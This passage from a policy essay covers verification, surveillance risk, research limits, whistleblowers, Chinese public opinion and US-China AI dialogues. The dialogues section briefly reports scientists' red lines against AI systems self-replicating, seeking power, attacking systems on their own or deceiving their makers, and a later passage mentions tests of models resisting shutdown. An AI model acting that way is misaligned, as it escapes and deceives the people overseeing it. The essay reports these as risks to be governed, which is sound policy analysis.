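Worldwide inspection also raises an older fear that a global authority could make tyranny permanent. In *The totalitarian threat*, the American economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treated lasting totalitarian rule as a global catastrophic risk. He asked whether the short duration of the twentieth century's main totalitarian regimes was inherent to totalitarianism or just luck.

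Caplan's answer, in extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), centres on succession, because a totalitarian state needs each new leader to believe in the system. While free countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad can weaken their faith. Under a world government, there would be no free countries abroad to compare with. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one.

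Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. In a passage he quoted on Econlib in 2008, he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat".

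An agency that inspects data centres is very different from a world government, because its members would still be separate countries and a Chinese official could still see how people live in Canada. Caplan's argument applies more strongly to a regulator that made every country adopt the same controls on speech and research, or punished outsiders so severely that no alternative survived.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, starts from the opposite danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop every individual, states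 can't reliably solve their most serious shared problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom illustrates the policing that might be necessary with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. If a single misuse of some biological technology could kill billions, he argues, a country that refused such controls to protect privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists.

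Bostrom offers no overall verdict on global surveillance. He regards whether his hypothesis is true as an open question, and he says almost nothing about the familiar objections to surveillance, though he states that this does not mean they are weak. He also warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests that it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and monitoring scientists in some laboratories.

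His case for watching everyone depends on a weapon that individuals can make from things they can easily get. Frontier AI does not fit that description as long as training it takes thousands of scarce chips. It would fit much better after time t in the formula, or once a dangerous model was free to download.

The usual reply to Caplan is that refusing to regulate AI may also concentrate power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime could come to dominate the world without a world government, by conquest or by taking control of a great power. Amodei fears that the winner of an unregulated AI race might be able to do either. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks, also calls this "a tall order", because the regime would still have to eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and political change.

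Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but a security agency could use the same argument to justify almost any system it wanted. As in the break-even calculation, a negotiator has to count the risk of tyranny from both the regulator and the AI race.

### Testing a limit on research

Limits on computing power do not stop people from finding better ways to use it. Scher cites a finding that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. This is the main argument for restricting research itself, but such restrictions bring an AI agreement into conflict with free expression and scientific freedom.

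The covenant on civil and political rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. Neither the United States nor China has ratified both.

A government's restriction on expression must pass three tests. It must have a clear basis in law (legality). It must be needed for a legitimate aim, such as national security or public health (necessity). And it must not do more harm than the aim justifies, or be used when a milder measure would work (proportionality).

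One of Scher's measures, which is a good test case, would require researchers at declared high-risk organisations to submit their results to the verification authorities before publishing them. The US Atomic Energy Act already does something similar for nuclear weapons by making information about their design secret by default.

**Legality** depends on how a rule defines restricted research. A ban on results "likely to advance frontier AI" would fail, because researchers could not know in advance what it covered and officials could stretch it to suit themselves. A rule could instead cover new methods that cut the computation needed to reach a set score by more than half. Scher deliberately leaves the boundary of restricted research open, so his proposal can't pass the legality test until someone defines it.

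**Necessity** is easier to argue in principle. Preventing mass death is a legitimate aim, and the finding about eight chips suggests that hardware limits would not be enough. But a restriction that doesn't work can't be necessary. Scher concedes that AI methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to keep secret, and other researchers may rediscover them. Review might therefore delay the spread of a method by months or years, and governments would have to show that they were using the delay to build defences.

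**Proportionality** requires the mildest rule that would work. Before blocking a whole paper, reviewers could ask the author to remove a few technical details. They could have 30 days to object, and the author could then publish unless a court upheld the objection. The rule should exempt studies of AI's harms, including tests of censorship like Pan and Xu's, and should expire unless governments renew it.

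Secrecy can also shield officials from criticism. Bostrom recalls that the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The article's writer, Howard Morland, argued that letting a few experts put subjects off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on unchallenged.

A short, reviewable delay for a narrow class of papers from large laboratories could pass all three tests. A duty on every computer scientist would probably fail the third. Banning the research itself would be even harder to justify, because enforcing the ban could mean searching private notes and imprisoning people for experiments they never published. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Fear strong enough to do that would probably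 also drive people away from research that remained legal.

### Safeguards for inspection

Several safeguards limit what inspectors learn. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving them enough access to rule out a forbidden training run, but not enough to see exactly what the computers are doing. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work with Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips. It lets two parties combine encrypted information that only an agreed program can read. The program could check a company's model and release a single result, such as whether the training run exceeded the limit. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version for safety tests with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could hack existing versions.

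An inspection program that reports only a yes or no protects trade secrets very well, but it protects people only if the question is harmless. Such a program could also report whether a named person had discussed a strike. All parties should therefore have to approve the program and every change to it. Bostrom's similar idea of "structured transparency" would require several independent parties to consent before a monitoring system could operate, and each would receive only the information it needed.

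Unclear results will make these limits harder to keep. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and read the company's code themselves only as a last resort. The agreement should specify who can authorise each step, or an inspector could use a vague suspicion to get access to everything.

Drawing inspectors from several countries makes it harder for one government to misuse their findings. Neutral inspectors are easier to trust, but they lack the intelligence services of the major powers. One compromise is a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Scher suggests having an international judge, whom the host country has accepted, issue warrants for searches. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the host country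 has no right to refuse, but none has ever done so.

Who else attends the interviews also matters. Scher suggests that a researcher's home government might oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In China, this would mean asking engineers to report their government's violations in front of its officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a better arrangement, with interviews in neutral places and guarantees of privacy and safety.

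Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data for only a few days, keeping it in the owner's country, and exempting people who own small amounts. Local storage protects the data from foreign spies but not from the local police, so early deletion protects dissidents better. The agreement should also forbid governments from using inspection data to prosecute anyone for an unrelated offence.

### Protecting whistleblowers

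Whistleblowers are among the least intrusive sources of evidence, since they report a violation without anyone monitoring all their colleagues. A large AI project also has many workers who are well placed to notice a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A secret project could be much smaller, but it would still need people to build and run its data centre.

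Baker and colleagues' plan assumes that a government may be watching its engineers' phones and computers. Companies would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Employees could privately compare their employer's declarations with what they knew. The plan also allows for rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. In the United States, a similar programme for financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

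*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that states would sign a strict treaty only if worry about AI were already widespread, so some insiders would probably come forward. But worry is not enough if speaking out means prison. American employees fired for reporting a violation can sue, although American AI companies have also tried to silence critics. In China, the courts answer to the Communist Party, so an engineer who exposed a secret government project would have to seek protection from the government that ran it. Prosecutors could call the disclosure a leak of state secrets.

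Asylum helps only whistleblowers who can leave. Scher suggests extending it to their families, because a government can punish relatives who stay behind. Even abroad, a whistleblower might face an Interpol notice for an invented crime. Other members of the agreement could refuse to extradite whistleblowers and make retaliation a violation, but they would often struggle to prove why someone had disappeared.

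A lack of reported violations from an authoritarian state is therefore weak evidence that it is complying. Inspectors there would have to rely more on chip records and power readings, which don't depend on witnesses the government could intimidate, though it can still try to falsify the data.

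## Hearing people whom the governments do not represent

People in China rarely object to AI in public. Wang argued in June 2026 that this quiet shows "control, not consent". If Wang is right, a foreign negotiator could wrongly conclude from it that the Chinese government speaks for its people on AI.

One of Wang's cases is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. Lao criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019, and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand the state's control over citizens. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Wang also describes a man who dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. Police questioned him, and the public never learned what happened to him. The next year the city restricted the festivities to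 designated venues.

Some complaints are allowed. People discuss scams and job losses online, and a Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job. But few independent groups remain that could turn such complaints into pressure on the government.

Wang's cases are good evidence that critics of surveillance suffer for their criticism, but they cannot show how many people agree with those critics. Where speaking is dangerous, people's silence is poor evidence that they agree or that they disagree.

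The Human Rights Foundation (2026) took up Wang's argument in a statement on 2 July. It urged policymakers to approach any American-Chinese cooperation on AI with "clear-eyed caution", and said that they must not ignore censorship, surveillance and repression for the sake of guardrails. The statement relies on Wang's essay, so it adds an organisation's support but no new evidence. It also does not say what negotiators should do differently.

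### What surveys can show in a censored country

Wang accepts that many Chinese people like AI. She cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which researchers at the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents in China said AI's benefits for them personally outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

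Fear of the government probably doesn't explain most of that gap. The figure was even higher, at 74%, in Nigeria, where people can criticise their government much more freely. Respondents in emerging economies were generally more enthusiastic than those in rich ones. And two-thirds of the Chinese respondents admitted to at least moderate concerns about AI's possible harms, with job loss at or near the top of their list.

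Questions about the government itself are harder to ask. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, looked for signs of fear in the World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in about 100 countries. They compared how often people said "don't know" or gave no answer:

self-censorship = (share not answering questions about the regime) − (share not answering ordinary questions)

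The regime questions covered confidence in the government, democracy and human rights, while the ordinary ones covered subjects such as life satisfaction. Each country's score is the share of people who avoided the regime questions minus the share who avoided the ordinary ones, which corrects for people who avoid survey questions in general. Most authoritarian countries scored about the same as democracies, which suggests that their citizens did not find the regime questions very threatening. China was an exception, with some of the highest scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012. Women, older people and those outside the Communist Party were especially likely to avoid the questions, so the people with the least power were the most likely to be missing from the results.

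This method detects silence but misses false praise. A list experiment can detect some of it. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi Jinping. People report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 70% support Xi, although no one has said individually whether they do.

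When researchers tried this online in China in 2020, support for Xi fell from about 94% under direct questioning to between 65% and 70%. The share who said fear kept them from protesting rose from 8% to about 40%. An earlier face-to-face experiment, conducted in 2012 and 2013, found a gap of only four percentage points on trust in the central government. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although people in the earlier experiment may have felt less anonymous with an interviewer in the room.

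No one seems to have run a list experiment on AI in China. People probably answer more honestly about chatbots than about Xi, but a question about police cameras could be nearly as sensitive as one about Xi.

Even a perfectly anonymous survey would record opinions shaped by censorship. Wang reports that censors have removed articles in which writers asked whether China is becoming an "AI island" and warned that AI will lower the quality of creative work. People can sincerely hold an opinion that they formed without hearing the other side. A negotiator can therefore learn from a survey what Chinese people think now, but not what they would think after an open debate.

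### Whether the public wants agreements with rivals

The same survey asked whether international law and regulation should govern AI. Worldwide, 76% agreed and 9% disagreed, and a majority agreed in every country. But the question didn't specify which governments theirs would work with or what the trade-offs would be. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that Sanders has cited a poll in which 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Someone who opposes a race may still not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

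For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages, and whether it should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The survey was conducted years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current opinion, but it suggests that many voters see no contradiction between competing and cooperating.

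No published experiment appears to have tested whether support for an AI agreement depends on the partner's form of government. The closest evidence comes from research on war. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told British and American respondents about a country developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. Support for attacking its nuclear sites was 11 to 13 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy.

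For AI, that result could mean that voters who find dictatorships more threatening would refuse to deal with them, or that they would be more eager for a deal that restrains them. Governments could test this cheaply by describing the same limit on AI training to different groups of voters, while varying whether the partner holds elections, how it treats critics and how strong the inspections are. If a clause on human rights made voters more willing to support the agreement, negotiators would have a practical reason to ask for one.

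### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public discussion at the Capitol on the danger of losing control of AI. Two of the four speakers, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, came from North American universities. The other two, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online from China. Xue chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member.

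Zeng said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* reports that Xue described international efforts as fragmented and wanted the United States and China to find "safe zones" for cooperation despite their rivalry. Sanders also asked what China was doing to regulate AI, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Xue cited the 2023 rules on generative AI as an example of adapting to new technology. He admitted that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there", but did not mention that those rules require political censorship.

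Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had objected before the event. He accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, and said the real threat to safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy" and noted that the Chinese guests wanted the United Nations involved in creating guardrails. Fox News (2026) highlighted the two men's links to China's science ministry.

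Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. He added that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on safety, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports. This is a good answer to people who object to any contact. Bessent weakened his own case in September by leading the American side in the two governments' AI dialogue, although he could still argue that governments, not invited academics, should set standards.

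Rosen (2026) made a different criticism in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an opinion article for the American Enterprise Institute. He complained that advocates for democracy and privacy were "nowhere to be found" when Sanders invited guests from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights. Sanders's reply does not address this. Xue and Zeng can speak with authority about catastrophic risk, but both advise the Chinese government, so they could hardly speak for Lao Dongyan.

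Rosen also links the panel to a covert Chinese campaign that used fake social media comments to blame data centres for higher electricity bills. He gives no evidence that Xue or Zeng was involved, and OpenAI, which had reported the campaign, found no sign that it had spread far.

Sanders could have held a second session with a Chinese lawyer in exile or a researcher who studies surveillance of Uyghurs. Inviting either one to the same panel as Xue and Zeng might have kept those two away, or put them in danger if they had seemed to agree with the wrong remark.

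### What scientists' dialogues have produced

Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, Sen. Bernie Sanders called on the U.S. and Chinese leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Scientists from both countries had agreed on some red lines two years earlier, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, has convened five of these meetings since October 2023. Participants have included two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

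At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber-attacks on its own or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called for emergency agreements between governments and for research on verification. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt mainly with deceptive AI.

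No government has adopted the red lines as binding rules. China's 2026 safety framework covers several of the same dangers, which might reflect the scientists' influence, but its drafters could have read about them elsewhere. None of the five red lines concerns censorship or mass surveillance. That probably made agreement easier, but it also means the dialogues do little for people who mainly fear the police.

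The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019, with a more modest result, a published glossary of how each country defines AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes the glossary as more precise than any US government document on AI terms, but notes that there is no process for adding its definitions to American standards. At the two governments' first formal talks on AI, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). A glossary could not have given the two sides the same goals, but it would have helped them clear up the misunderstanding sooner.

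China Focus also warns that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the government's position. This uncertainty matters more for assurances about what happens inside Chinese laboratories than for test results that others can repeat.

### Checks before working together

Organisers of joint research need to know who else uses a partner's work. In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. Human Rights Watch had already reported in 2017 that iFlytek supplied voice-identification systems to police, including in Xinjiang, where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs. The US government restricted exports to iFlytek in October 2019, and MIT ended the collaboration early in 2020.

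The subject of the research matters as much as the partner. Kenneth Kidd, a geneticist at Yale, shared DNA samples with scientists from the forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The scientists used them to research how to distinguish Uyghurs from other ethnic groups. When *The New York Times* reported this in 2019, Kidd said he had thought of it as ordinary scientific collaboration.

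Official lists are not enough to prevent such cases. The United States placed the forensic institute under export restrictions in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, then lifted them in November 2023 to secure Chinese help against fentanyl. A university that checked only the list would have found a warning in 2022 and none in 2024, regardless of the institute's conduct. Researchers should also look at police contracts, patents and co-authors, such as the Hikvision engineer on the Tibetan-language paper.

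Joint tests of whether a model resists shutdown give little help to a police force. Work on speaker identification and the monitoring of minority languages does help police, so foreign researchers should refuse to do it with Chinese state laboratories. Methods that make models refuse requests pose an intermediate risk, since censors could also use them. Scientists could limit joint work on these methods to refusals about weapons, and publish the results openly so that no partner gets special access.

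Chinese participants face risks that their foreign colleagues do not. Rahile Dawut, a Uyghur anthropologist who worked with many foreign scholars, disappeared in December 2017. Her life sentence for endangering state security became public only in 2023. AI safety scholars are in much less danger while their government approves of the subject, but that approval can end. Organisers can tell participants in advance who will attend, let them decline topics and ask before recording or quoting them.

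Organisers should avoid publicly asking a Chinese guest to condemn the treatment of Uyghurs. The guest could repeat the official position or risk punishment by criticising it, and the audience would learn little from either answer. Foreign participants can raise the subject themselves. Private meetings are safer but harder for outsiders to check, so organisers should at least publish the agenda, the funders and any agreed statement.

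### Giving outsiders a hearing

Democracies have also kept people out of talks on AI. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling it a "closed-door event" and a "missed opportunity". Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Amnesty International, Privacy International and Britain's Trades Union Congress among the signatories, along with an international federation representing 191 million workers. The signatories objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules, while people who had lost a job because of an algorithm were left out.

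The British government invited some independent groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, but it also listed the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, under "academia and civil society". The signatories could at least publish their complaint and criticise the prime minister by name without being imprisoned.

Wider participation need not draw attention away from catastrophic risk, because most groups outside government put safety first at the UN's 2026 dialogue. Organisers may still fear that it would, given the letter's focus on present harms.

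There are several ways to include outsiders, and governments have found ways to frustrate each of them.

| Method | What outsiders can do | How governments can frustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Event alongside a summit | Reach the press and sympathetic delegates | Ignore it |
| Written comments | Point out faults in a draft | Ask too late to change anything |
| Observer seats | Follow the talks and speak | Refuse accreditation |
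| Independent reports | Give experts evidence about a country | Punish the people who supply it |
| Voting seats | Help to decide | Appoint loyal organisations |

Accreditation is especially easy to abuse. In May 2016 a UN committee that included China and Russia rejected an application from the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press-freedom group. A larger UN body overturned the decision two months later. In 2017 UN guards removed Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur leader, from a forum on indigenous peoples in New York. Wu Hongbo, the Chinese diplomat who headed the responsible UN department, later told Chinese state television that he had ordered the removal. An AI body should therefore leave accreditation to a panel whose members come from different countries, require written reasons for any refusal, and allow appeals.

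Independent reports can work even when the people concerned have no seat. In August 2018 a UN committee on racial discrimination questioned China about reports that it was holding up to a million Uyghurs, drawing partly on evidence from exiles and researchers. China denied that the camps existed, but two months later it described them as training centres. But supplying evidence can be deadly. Cao Shunli, who had campaigned for ordinary people to have a say in China's reports to the UN, tried to fly to Geneva for human rights training in September 2013. Police detained her at Beijing airport, and she died in custody six months later. People inside an authoritarian state need a way to send evidence without travelling or giving their names.

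Exiles can speak more openly than people still in the country, but nobody elected them, and their knowledge of conditions at home may be out of date. A body that sets AI rules should treat them as witnesses whose claims it can check, not ask them to speak for a whole people. It should also keep their names confidential to protect their relatives.

The International Labour Organization goes furthest by giving votes to people outside government. Each country sends four delegates: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, but this does not guarantee independence from the government. China's worker delegate comes from the official trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls.

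But the ILO also lets delegates complain about abuses in other countries. After Poland's communist government suppressed the independent union Solidarity, French and Norwegian worker delegates filed a complaint in 1982, and an ILO commission later found that Poland had violated the right to organise. An AI body could copy this rule. A Kenyan or Brazilian delegate from outside government could ask why a member state had punished an engineer for reporting an accident, even if that state had sent only delegates loyal to its government.
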